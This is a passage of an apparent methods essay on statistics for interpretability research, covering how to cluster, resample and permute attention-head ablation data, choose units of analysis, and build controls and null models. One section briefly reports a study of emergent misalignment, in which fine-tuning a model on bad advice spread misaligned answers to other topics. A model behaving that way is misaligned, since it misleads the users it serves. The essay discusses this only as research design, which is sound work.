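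Researchers can cluster by both head and prompt. They calculate one variance with heads as clusters and another with prompts as clusters, add them, and subtract the variance obtained by treating every cell as its own cluster. The subtraction removes the extra copy of the term that min-F′ includes twice. In the example with 200 prompts, the expected result is 1.771 + 1.285 − 0.035 = 3.021 thousandths, which matches the variance formula. If heads in a layer are related, layers can replace heads as the clusters.

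#### Resampling whole heads or prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on resampled data. To measure the uncertainty that comes from heads, the researcher draws 144 heads at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts for each one, and recalculates the slope. The standard deviation of the slope over a few thousand repetitions is its standard error. Drawing individual cells instead would treat them as independent, as pooling does.

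Resampling heads leaves out Var(s)/P, and resampling prompts leaves out Var(u)/(HS). Resampling both together includes every term but counts the e term about three times. This makes little difference if e contributes as little as in the table above.

If heads in a layer are related, the bootstrap should resample whole layers. Basavaraj and Kumar's code supports this, although their figure comparing models shows estimates without intervals. GPT-2's 12 layers may be too few for this method. Its five heads with the strongest induction attention are all in layers 5, 6 and 7, and about 3% of resamples would contain none of those layers, leaving the slope to be estimated entirely from heads with lower scores.

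A single dominant head causes a similar problem even with 144 heads. Each head is missing from about 37% of resamples, so if one head produces most of the slope, the resampled slopes will split into two groups, and their overall standard deviation won't describe the spread within either group.

#### Shuffling role scores within layers

A permutation test asks how often a slope this large would appear if the role scores were assigned at random. In a restricted permutation, the researcher shuffles the scores only among heads in the same layer and leaves each head's effects as they are. This preserves any relation between layer and role, and between layer and effect. After N shuffles, the p-value is

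p = (1 + number of shuffled slopes at least as large) / (1 + N).

It does not require normally distributed effects, which is useful because a few heads often have far larger effects than the rest.

The test requires the heads in a layer to be exchangeable, meaning that if role and effect are unrelated, every assignment of scores within the layer is equally likely. A score that grows with output size would violate this, and the test would then detect the influence of size. Exchangeability also fails if high-scoring heads have the same average effect as other heads but more variable effects, which can produce too many false positives.

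Heads that share keys and values are not exchangeable with heads in another group. If heads within a group have nearly identical scores, the researcher can shuffle whole groups, but this leaves few possible arrangements. Suppose the role occurs in three layers with two groups each, and exactly one group in each layer has it. There are only 2³ = 8 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.125. By contrast, if the role belongs to the five GPT-2 heads in layers 5 to 7 and heads are exchangeable within layers, there are 52,272 arrangements.

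Shuffling also treats the prompts as fixed. Like the regression on head-level means, it tests b + s̄.

### When the role varies by prompt

If the researcher measures the role on every prompt, for example as the head's attention to a particular word, each head can have its own slope, so the crossed model needs slopes that vary between heads as well as between prompts. It should also include each head's average role score and the deviation from that average as separate predictors, because the relation across heads can differ from the relation within them.

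Leaving out the varying slopes is much worse in this case. When Barr and colleagues also simulated experiments in which each word appeared under both conditions, a mixed model without varying slopes gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 words and 50% with 24. The full model's rates were 5.9% and 5.6%.

A simpler approach is to calculate one correlation per head and average them, as the study of driving agents did with its scenarios. It is common to convert each correlation first with Fisher's z:

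z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

The variance of z is about 1/(m − 3) for m independent prompts, almost regardless of the true correlation. For three heads with correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the z values are 0.20, 0.55 and 1.10. Their average is 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.55.

The standard error of the average z value depends on the claim. For these three heads alone, with 200 prompts each, it is 1/√(3 × 197), or 0.04, so the average is 15 standard errors from zero. Researchers who want to generalise to other heads should instead calculate it from the scatter of the three z values, which gives 0.26 and a p-value of 0.14.

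This method fails if prompts shift all the heads in the same direction. For example, a hard prompt might raise both the attention and the effect of every head, making all 144 correlations positive for the same reason. Subtracting each prompt's average over heads from both measures before computing the correlations removes this shared influence. Fisher's z is also infinite when r is exactly 1 or −1, which can easily happen with only three prompts.

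Repeated-measures correlation instead assumes that all heads have the same slope. The researcher subtracts each head's averages from its role measures and effects, then correlates the remaining values across all heads and prompts. This is the within-head correlation from the earlier pooling formula. With H heads and P prompts, its test has HP − H − 1 degrees of freedom, which accounts for the subtracted averages.

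If slopes differ between heads, the p-value can be far too small. Suppose the true correlations of 20 heads scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each head has 200 prompts. The average correlation has a standard error of about 0.047, but the test uses about 0.016, so roughly half of such studies would find a significant relation for heads in general. The method works best when the plotted lines for the heads are close to parallel.

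### Simple tests or a full model?

Benito-Santos and colleagues argue that averaging discards real variability and makes effects harder to detect. McNabb and Murayama's equivalence result contradicts this for complete data with equal groups, but mixed models have a clearer advantage when data are missing.

Benito-Santos and colleagues trained three multilingual models to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, with three tasks and two scoring methods, which gave 36 results. Using a mixed model, they found better performance in English (p = 0.011). When they deleted 10% of the results at random and refitted the mixed model, they still found the difference in 95% of the trials. With 20% deleted, they found it in 53%. They also found the difference in the complete data using repeated-measures analysis of variance, a traditional alternative, but that method could not give sensible estimates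 with even 5% of the results missing.

The traditional analysis gave a larger p-value on the complete data, 0.045, because it compared the language gap with how much the gap varied among the three models, which left only 2 degrees of freedom. The mixed model had no varying slope for language, and its test used 22 degrees of freedom. If the claim is about multilingual models in general, the sample is three models, so 0.045 is the more appropriate figure.

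Missing data should matter less for ablation studies because researchers can usually rerun a missing cell. A bigger worry is that the mixed model may fail to converge, meaning the software cannot reach a final set of estimates. Researchers have long disagreed about what to do when this happens.

Barr and colleagues recommend including every random effect the design allows. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, reply that such a model is often too complex for the data, and that this is typically why it fails to converge. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and three experimental factors. The full model had 72 parameters just for the variances and correlations of its random effects. It converged after 39,004 iterations, but the data supported far fewer dimensions of variation than it assumed. A much smaller model led to the same conclusions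 about the experimental factors.

The crossed model for one role score has four parameters instead of 72, so Bates and colleagues' objection is weak here. If k random terms vary by prompt, their variances and correlations require k(k + 1)/2 parameters. This model has two such terms, v_p and s_p, which require two variances and a correlation. The fourth parameter is the variance of u_h. But a model with seven role scores, each with its own slope on every prompt, would require 36 parameters for the prompts alone.

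A model's failure to converge is weak evidence that a term is unnecessary. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) reports simulations in which every random effect was real, yet the program lme4 often failed to converge when the data were moderately or severely unbalanced. In *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016), lme4 converged on one dataset only after the analysts removed everything except an intercept for each person. A Bayesian version of the full model converged and found variation in all the removed terms.

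Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, argue that the fullest model can miss real effects by including unnecessary terms, and that a simpler one can better balance false positives against power. Barr and colleagues found only a small loss of power in their simulations, even when the extra slopes had no variance. For head effects, I expect leaving out s_p to be the more serious error because it can cause so many false positives.

 

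Researchers can decide which terms to drop, and in what order, before they see the results. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants across many laboratories, set such an order, removing slopes first and intercepts last. A different order makes more sense for heads and prompts. The correlation between v_p and s_p can go first, because Barr and colleagues found almost the same rate of false positives without it (6.9%) as with it (7.0%) in tests with 12 words. The term v_p can go next, because it cancels out of the slope in a complete table. The terms s_p and u_h should stay as long as possible, since both add to the variance of b̂.

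Simple tests are easier to check than mixed models. A plot of the 144 head-level means shows whether three heads produce the whole slope, and a plot of the slopes for each prompt shows whether a few prompts do. This is harder to see in a mixed model's output. Mixed models also rest on assumptions that need checking, and Benito-Santos and colleagues recommend reporting whether the residuals look normally distributed with constant variance. On a complete table with one role score per head, the crossed model should give the same slope as the line through the means, so a different slope points to a mistake in the code or the data.

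## How far does a result extend beyond the heads and prompts tested?

A standard error reflects only the variation in what the analysis treats as a sample, so the right unit of analysis depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Replication it needs |
|---|---|
| Removing head 1 of layer 5 makes GPT-2 small worse at copying. | Distinct prompts of the kind the claim covers |
| In GPT-2 small, heads with higher induction scores have larger effects. | Heads |
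| Layer 5 of GPT-2 small depends on induction more than other layers do. | Layers |
| In language models, heads with higher induction scores have larger effects. | Separately trained models |

The last three claims also need enough prompts, because every head effect is an average over prompts. *Position* (2026) notes that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single checkpoint (a saved copy from one point in training). It is usually unknown whether the finding holds in a larger version of the model or in the same model trained from a different random seed.

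### Are the heads of one model a complete census?

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a study can measure all of them. One could argue that such a study needs no statistical test across heads, because these heads are the whole population and the correlation across them is a fact about GPT-2 small.

In survey statistics, when a study draws n units from a population of N, the sampling variance is multiplied by about 1 − n/N. Testing 36 of the 144 heads therefore leaves 75% of the variance from sampling heads, and testing all 144 leaves none. The objection is correct for a claim about these particular heads.

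The prompts are still a sample, so even a researcher who accepts the objection should report an interval based on resampling prompts. In the earlier example with 144 heads, leaving out the head term lowers the standard error of the slope from 0.055 to 0.036 with 200 prompts, but only from 0.121 to 0.113 with 20.

A census of a model's heads also doesn't explain why role and effect are correlated. In the invented three-head table, the correlation was 0.98, with a p-value of 0.12. If those were the model's only heads, no other head could change the correlation, but it would still be weak evidence that a head's role has anything to do with its effect.

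Most claims about roles go beyond one model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, discusses the objection that interpretability is idiographic (describing individual cases) and not nomothetic (looking for general laws). Trott accepts that generalization would then be no concern, but replies that researchers seem to want findings that hold across models.

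To generalize beyond the 144 heads tested, an analysis treats them as a sample of the heads that training could have produced. But they all come from one training run, so a test across these heads cannot show how much the relation between head role and output change varies from run to run.

### Counting prompts

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* fine-tuned a model on bad advice about one topic and measured how far the bad behavior spread to others. Counting clusters of related prompts instead of single answers reduces its sample sizes considerably:

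| Set of answers | Answers scored | Prompt clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements at the first training step | 5,200 | 8 |
| Tests of interventions | 2,100 | 83 |
| Tests of training on several topics | 670 | 52 |

The choice of unit affected one of the conclusions. The study restricted which weights fine-tuning could change and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers. Counting every prompt variant separately gave a reduction of 0.541 and a one-sided p-value of 0.033. Counting clusters instead gave a larger reduction of 0.647 but a p-value of 0.052.

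The choice of unit also matters for negative results. Another test in the study, intended to rule out effects larger than 0.4 standard deviations, found no effect. With the 195 prompt variants as units, the test could reliably detect effects as small as 0.335 standard deviations. This threshold is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of units, so with the 75 clusters as units it would be about 0.335 × √(195/75) = 0.54. The study therefore reports only that it failed to find an effect, which is the right conclusion because the test could have missed an effect of 0.5 standard deviations.

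In activation patching, the sample consists of pairs of prompts. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) used 140 prompts about objects that swap places to test how much the choice of partner prompt matters. Mazaheri patched 42 components of a model, including whole layers and single heads, and repeated the experiment with four random assignments of partners.

After correction for multiple tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant in the four assignments of partners. Only 14 were significant in all four. Of the 12 that were significant in some assignments but not others, 10 were single heads with very small effects. A study with one set of partners could easily have reported several of these heads as real findings.

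Testing more prompts can also settle an unclear result. In another of Mazaheri's experiments, the model had to identify a passage's language by giving the symbol that stood for it. Patching layer 36 from a prompt in a second language made the model choose the second language's symbol more often than the other wrong answers. With 60 prompts, the difference was 0.067, but the 95% interval (−0.025 to 0.167) included zero. With 150 prompts, the difference was 0.113, and the interval (0.057 to 0.177) excluded zero.

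### When the claim is about a layer

Mazaheri also compared layer 39 of this model, Qwen3.6-27B, with three other layers to see whether its heads attended to the passage an unusual amount when the task required knowing the language. The comparison used 200 prompts and the 24 heads in each layer.

The size of the difference between layer 39 and the other layers depended heavily on how Mazaheri calculated it. The largest increase in attention in layer 39 was 4.5 times the median increase in the other layers, but the largest of 24 values will usually exceed a median. When Mazaheri shuffled the heads among the four layers, a random layer scored 3.46 on the same measure. The ratio of the medians was 1.90, and the ratio of the largest increases was only 1.16.

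Mazaheri reported the 1.90 without a p-value because "the inferential unit for a claim about a layer is the layer". There were four layers, so a layer picked at random had a 25% chance of ranking highest. Testing heads individually would not have helped, since 94 of the 96 showed a significant change.

Measuring more layers would have helped only a little. This 64-layer model uses standard attention in every fourth layer, so there are 16 such layers. Even if layer 39 ranked first among all of them, the p-value from its rank would be 1/16, or about 0.06. Stronger evidence would require testing other models with a comparable layer.

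Mazaheri looked for a comparable layer in a second model, gemma-4-31B-it, using the experiment in which patching changes the model's answer. The comparison used relative depth because the models have different numbers of layers. The clearest effects were between 56% and 66% of the way through Qwen3.6-27B and at 60% in gemma-4-31B-it. This is encouraging, but it covers only two models. A third, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved the unpatched task only 61% of the time, too rarely for the experiment to be informative.

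### Other training runs

Researchers who repeat a study in another model must decide what should match. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job after retraining. Trott's 2025 paper proposes five ways heads in different models could correspond: what they do, where they are, when they develop during training, how they connect to other components, and what their weights look like.

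Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in 36 Pythia models, with nine random seeds for each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their location was less consistent, and at the smallest size they tended to be in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

Nine seeds per size is a good sample for claims about retraining the same model. But Trott's claim that these heads develop earlier in larger models (p < 0.001) rests on only four sizes, because all nine seeds of a given size share one architecture. Four unrelated values would fall in a predicted order 1 time in 24. Trott's regression allowed for differences between seeds but not for differences other than size between the four architectures, so the p-value is probably too small.

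Trott also correlated the development of these heads between every pair of models and ran an ordinary regression on those correlations. The 36 models form 630 pairs, and each model appears in 35 of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

These results cover attention but not the effects of removing heads. Rivière and Trott (2025) measured both in *Start Making Sense(s)*, using ambiguous words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, then disabled these heads' attention and measured how well the model's representations still predicted human judgments of meaning.

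In Pythia-14M, disabling two such heads in layer 3 did more damage than disabling two others from the same layer. The effect was about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads instead of 24, and there was no difference in the layer that best predicted human judgments.

Rivière and Trott repeated the attention measurements in nine seeds of Pythia-14M. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. But they ablated heads in only one training run of each model size. Their regression for Pythia-14M used up to 154 checkpoints, but these all came from that one run, and neighboring checkpoints have similar weights. The regression's small p-values are therefore not evidence that the result would hold for other heads or other runs.

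The measured effect of an ablation can change considerably when the system is retrained. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) trained a system for a control task on top of a frozen copy of the language model Gemma 4 31B. In the original run, removing a particular head lowered performance by 53.3 points, 3.2 times the loss from removing a comparison head. Over five seeds, including the original, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to 3.20. The original run had the highest ratio, and the other four averaged about 1.5.

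The head did more damage than the comparison head in all five runs, but the reported p-value of 0.039 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give 0.078. Gemma stayed frozen, so every run tested the same two heads. The five runs are therefore replicates for a claim about this pair of heads in newly trained systems, but not for a claim about heads with the same role.

### Other models

Huang repeated the GPT-2 small analysis on DistilGPT2, which has 72 heads, and again found heads that did more damage than controls on new prompts. These heads were in different positions from those in GPT-2 small, and Huang treats the result as a replication of the method, not as evidence of a shared role. DistilGPT2's developers trained it to imitate GPT-2 small, so the two models are not independent.

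Removing heads that meet the same definition of a role can have different effects in different models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models. This had a clear effect in four models but little effect in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, where other heads seem to have compensated. A study of only the four models with a clear effect would have missed this difference.

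The number of models tested also limits how confidently one can say that a finding is common. Pinier and colleagues studied 17 models and found heads that attend to the odd one out in all 17, and heads that attend to repeated elements in 13. If the models were an independent random sample, the 95% interval for the share of models with such heads would be 80% to 100% for the first type and 50% to 93% for the second.

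But nearly all of these models belong to two families. If we count only three independent cases, finding the heads in all three is compatible with a true share as low as 29%. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes.

Testing whether role predicts effect across models is easier in one respect, because each model provides one slope or correlation and researchers don't have to match heads between models. However, the role score and the output measure must mean the same thing in every model.

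### How many heads are enough?

For a correlation across n independent heads, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a true correlation of about

r = tanh(2.80 / √(n − 3)).

Here tanh reverses Fisher's z, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. The last column of the table assumes a design effect of 2, which halves the effective number of heads. The earlier calculation gave about the same design effect for 12 heads per layer and an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

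| Model | Heads | Detectable r if heads are independent | Detectable r with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 24 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| DistilGPT2 | 72 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Noise in the measured effects weakens these correlations. In Pythia-160M, which also has 144 heads, the mean effects had an estimated reliability of 0.59. A measured correlation of 0.23 would therefore require a correlation of about 0.23 / √0.59 = 0.30 with the noise-free effects.

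In large models, even a very weak correlation between role and effect can be statistically significant. With 5,120 independent heads, a correlation of 0.03 has a p-value of 0.03, but role score explains less than 0.1% of the variance in effect. If role and effect are roughly normal and we pick two heads at random, the one with the higher role score has the larger effect only 51% of the time.

Even the p-value of 0.03 is too small if heads in the same layer resemble each other. Llama-3.1-70B has 64 heads in each of its 80 layers. If the intraclass correlation within layers is 0.1 for both the role scores and the unexplained part of the effects, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.63, which raises the p-value to 0.09.

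### When to add prompts, heads or models

Suppose a researcher has tested 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 20 prompts and wants a more precise estimate of the slope between role and effect. The table uses the variance formula and invented values from the earlier example, along with an assumed standard deviation of 0.15 nats per unit of role score for the true slope across models. The standard errors for one model include the head term because they apply to heads of this kind in general.

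| Models | Heads per model | Prompts per model | Ablated runs | Standard error for one model | Standard error for models in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 20 | 720 | 0.144 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 36 | 200 | 7,200 | 0.091 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 36 | 2,000 | 72,000 | 0.084 | 0.172 |
| 1 | 144 | 200 | 28,800 | 0.055 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 144 | 2,000 | 288,000 | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 144 | 20 | 28,800 | 0.121 | 0.061 |

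For a claim about one model, adding prompts is the best first step because prompts account for most of the variance in the original design. Going from 20 to 200 prompts lowers the standard error from 0.144 to 0.091. Most of the remaining variance then comes from heads, so testing the other 108 heads lowers the standard error further, to 0.055. Increasing the prompts to 2,000 instead lowers it only to 0.084 and takes two and a half times as many runs as testing the extra heads.

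For a claim about models in general, neither step helps much, because with one model the standard error cannot fall below 0.15, the standard deviation between models. If the researcher instead spreads 28,800 runs over ten models, with only 20 prompts each, the standard error falls from 0.160 to 0.061. An average slope of 0.2 would then be more than three standard errors from zero instead of 1.25.

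A single model provides no way to estimate how much slopes vary between models. Two models provide an estimate, but it is so imprecise that the average slope must be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 2.8 with five models and 2.3 with ten.

The standard error of 0.061 applies if each model gets its own 20 prompts. If all ten models share the same 20, and those prompts shift the slope by the same amount in every model, averaging over models does not reduce the error from the choice of prompts. The standard error would then be 0.122, twice as large for the same number of runs.

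## Which controls does an intervention need?

More prompts, heads and models make an estimate more precise, but a precise estimate can still be misleading. The code may not remove the head it is supposed to remove, or removing almost any other head might do the same damage. Controls are comparisons that test for such possibilities. Huang's study of GPT-2 small is a good example because it has several controls, some of which changed its conclusions.

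### Does the code remove one head?

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads sends 64 numbers into the output projection, which combines the numbers from all the heads to produce each of its 768 outputs. Setting the first 64 outputs to zero therefore doesn't remove the first head.

A toy layer with two heads shows why zeroing one output after the projection doesn't remove one head. Suppose head A produces 2, head B produces 3, and the projection outputs their sum (5) and their difference, A minus B (−1). Removing A means setting its 2 to zero before the projection, which gives 3 and −3. Removing B the same way gives 2 and 2. Zeroing the first output after the projection instead gives 0 and −1, which matches neither result.

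Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared the faulty method with the correct one on the same copying prompts. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five would also have no overlap 84% of the time, so the faulty method was about as useful as picking heads at random. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again had no overlap.

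Results from faulty intervention code would not look suspicious, since the model still runs and its output still changes, so the code needs direct tests. Huang's tests confirm that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's 64 inputs to the projection, leaves the other inputs alone, and can be undone exactly. Basavaraj and Kumar rebuild the heads' outputs from their attention weights and value vectors and compare them with the projection's actual input. In Pythia-160M, the relative error was 0.0002 with the heads in the right order and 1.39 or more when the layout was wrong.

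### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when a correct ablation has a large effect. On the copying task, removing one of the five heads that Huang selected lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 nats. A drop of that size reduces a typical probability of 0.44 to about 0.29, which may barely change the model's near-perfect accuracy.

The zero accuracy on arithmetic is a particular problem for claims that a head is specific to one task. A head that lowered copying accuracy would look specific to copying, because arithmetic accuracy could not fall any further.

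The usual bootstrap confidence interval also fails when every answer is wrong. Resampling 200 wrong answers can never produce a right one, so the reported interval for arithmetic accuracy runs from 0% to 0%. An exact binomial interval would run from 0% to 1.8%.

### Choosing heads and testing them on different prompts

If a researcher picks the heads with the largest measured effects, those measurements will be too large on average, because the selection favours heads whose effects came out high by chance on those prompts (selection bias). Suppose none of 144 heads has a real effect, and their average effects over 100 prompts scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. The five largest averages will have a mean of about 0.065 nats, but on new prompts the same five heads will average about zero.

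When heads do differ, selection exaggerates the differences. If the true effects and the noise are roughly normal, then

expected effect on new prompts = average of all heads + reliability × (observed effect − average of all heads).

Basavaraj and Kumar's measurements of head effects in Pythia-160M had a split-half reliability of 0.42. Heads chosen for their large effects on one half of the documents would therefore keep only about 42% of their lead on the other half. This figure is approximate because the reliability is a rank correlation. Randomly chosen heads have no such inflation, so comparing the two groups on the documents used for selection would favour the selected heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that neuroscience analyses that were similarly not independent of the selection produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

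The remedy is to measure the selected heads on held-out data. Huang divided 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured them on the other. The figure of 0.412 nats comes from the second half. The effects of all 144 heads had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the halves, so selection bias was probably small here, but one can't know that without the second half.

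Both halves used the same sentence format and the same pool of words. The result therefore covers new combinations of words, but not new formats. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, kept their data further apart. They studied Pythia models early in training, when the models get the John and Mary task wrong by preferring the repeated name. To find heads that contribute to the mistake, they worked in stages:

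1. They replaced each head's output on one set of prompts and kept the heads whose replacement helped, which left 21 of 144 in the official Pythia-160M.
2. They ranked these heads on a separate set of prompts and fixed the final list.
3. They divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two groups with nothing in common. One group supplied the average outputs that would replace the heads' normal outputs, and the other supplied the test prompts.

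Replacing the listed heads' outputs raised the logit difference in favour of the right name by 0.804 in this model and by 0.180 to 0.381 in three others. All four confidence intervals were above zero, even though Dahiya and Blondin resampled whole templates instead of treating each prompt as independent. Only two of the four intervals were above zero on their stricter measure, in which the right name had to gain on an unrelated third name as well as on the repeated one.

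### Comparing with random heads and heads in the same layers

A held-out effect of 0.412 nats may still be ordinary for this model. To find out, Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with another 1,000 sets that excluded the selected heads but had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. The effects below are in nats, and the ranges cover the middle 90% of control sets.

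| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

Each figure averages the effects of removing heads one at a time. The controls therefore needed no extra runs of the model, but they cannot measure the effect of removing several heads together, as Pinier and colleagues did in their cumulative ablations of 17 models.

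No control set did as well as the selected heads in either model. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test. If k of B control sets do at least as well as the selected set, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), which here is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the selected set were no different from the control sets, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,001 sets, so it would come first 1 time in 1,001. Using k/B would give a p-value of zero, as if chance could never produce such a result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that (k + 1)/(B + 1) keeps false positives at or below the intended rate for any number of control sets. With 20 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

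The 1,000 draws in the same-layer comparison all come from the same 31 heads. The selected heads are heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11, which leaves nine other heads in layer 0 and eleven each in layers 1 and 11. Each of the nine heads in layer 0 appears in a third of the control sets, and together they account for 60% of the control average. More draws would make the p-value more exact but would not add any heads to the comparison.

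Huang chose the heads for their large effects, so the p-value of 0.001 is evidence that heads with large effects on some copying prompts also have large effects on others, which the rank correlation of 0.974 had already shown. The test does not show whether a role score predicts effects, because Huang did not use one to select the heads. None of the selected heads is among the five with the strongest induction attention in GPT-2 small, even though induction heads should help with this task. Huang does not claim that the selected heads perform induction.

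To test a role, a researcher could choose the five heads with the highest role scores and compare their effects with those of the same kinds of control sets. This would also avoid selection bias in the effects, as long as the role scores came from different prompts than the effects did.

### Is the effect specific to one task?

Removing a head may impair copying only because it impairs the model's performance in general. To control for this, Huang subtracted the selected heads' average effect on arithmetic from their average effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats in GPT-2 small, so removing these heads reduced performance on arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds of the reduction on copying.

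Random sets of five heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats, but the middle 90% ranged from −0.130 to 0.163. The p-value was 0.078, so about 77 of the 1,000 random sets showed at least as much specificity. Huang then repeated the analysis once with 500 prompts per task, having decided beforehand to report any result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274.

More prompts would give better estimates of the effects but would not narrow the range for random sets much, because that range comes largely from real differences between heads. With a range like the original one, the difference for five heads would have to exceed about 0.16 nats to be significant, however many prompts the study used.

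In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats and the p-value was 0.001. The evidence for specificity is therefore strong in DistilGPT2 but weak in a closely related model. It is also weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because this comparison used only random heads and not heads from the same layers.

Arithmetic is a questionable control task because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so a head cannot be necessary for doing them. The loss of 0.273 nats may reflect something more general, such as how much probability the model gives to a number after an equals sign. The effect on arithmetic is two-thirds as large as the effect on copying when measured in nats, but far smaller when measured in probability, which falls from about 0.0006 to 0.0004 for arithmetic and from 0.44 to 0.29 for copying. A second task that the model performs about as well as copying would make the comparison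 easier to interpret.

### Testing many heads

Huang tests one set of heads chosen in advance. If a study instead tests all 144 heads separately at the 5% level, and none has a real effect, it will produce about seven false positives on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.00035. With 1,000 control draws per head, no head could pass, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Each head would need at least 2,879 draws.

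Holm's method also limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but is less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/m, and counts every result up to that rank as significant.

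Suppose five heads have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.600.

| Method | Thresholds, from smallest p-value to largest | Significant heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 for all | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 0.01 for all | 1 |
| Holm | 0.010, 0.0125, 0.017, 0.025, 0.050 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 4 |

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for heads worth studying further, where a few false positives are acceptable. Holm is better for making a separate claim about each head. Its guarantee also holds however the tests are related, whereas the standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg requires tests that are independent or positively related in a particular way.

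Kendiukhov applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 95 tests in a study of single-cell models, and 63 remained significant. With a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, roughly three of those 63 could be false positives. This assumes that each p-value is correct. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a p-value that was calculated by counting prompts as heads.

### Dead salmon and random networks

A famous 2009 study shows the danger of not correcting for multiple tests. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found "active" spots in the salmon's brain because it did not correct for the number of locations tested.

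*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that correcting for multiple tests will solve only the easiest cases. It proposes running the whole analysis on a null model, a network that cannot contain the mechanism being tested for, such as one with the same architecture but random weights. If the analysis finds the mechanism there too, its result for the trained network is not good evidence of the mechanism.

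One of its experiments used BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The classifier did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but it was not significantly better at any layer than the classifiers trained on the random copies. A random network still gives different words different vectors, which is presumably enough for a classifier to learn from.

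A researcher could apply the same test to role scores by computing the correlation between role score and effect in, say, 100 copies of GPT-2 small with random weights, then counting how many of these correlations are at least as strong as the trained model's. Each network would supply one value, so the test would not treat related heads as independent observations. It could detect a correlation that comes from the architecture, for example because role score and effect both depend on a head's depth or output size.

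*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. Passing it would show that training produced the correlation, but not that the role did. Other null models provide stricter tests. For instance, a partly trained network could show whether the correlation existed before the model learned the task.

### Does the patch carry the computation?

Activation patching needs different controls because it adds information as well as removing it. Quirke (2026) tested whether a head's output could carry a computation from one prompt to another in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering questions that add hours to a time or subtract hours from it.

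There was already good evidence that certain heads mattered for these questions. Removing five of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, while the largest loss on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats. Restoring the normal output of the most important one, head 0 of layer 0, repaired 82% of the damage when done while the model read the prompt, but only 6% when done while the model produced the answer. These results could mean that this head gives the rest of the model information about which operation to perform.

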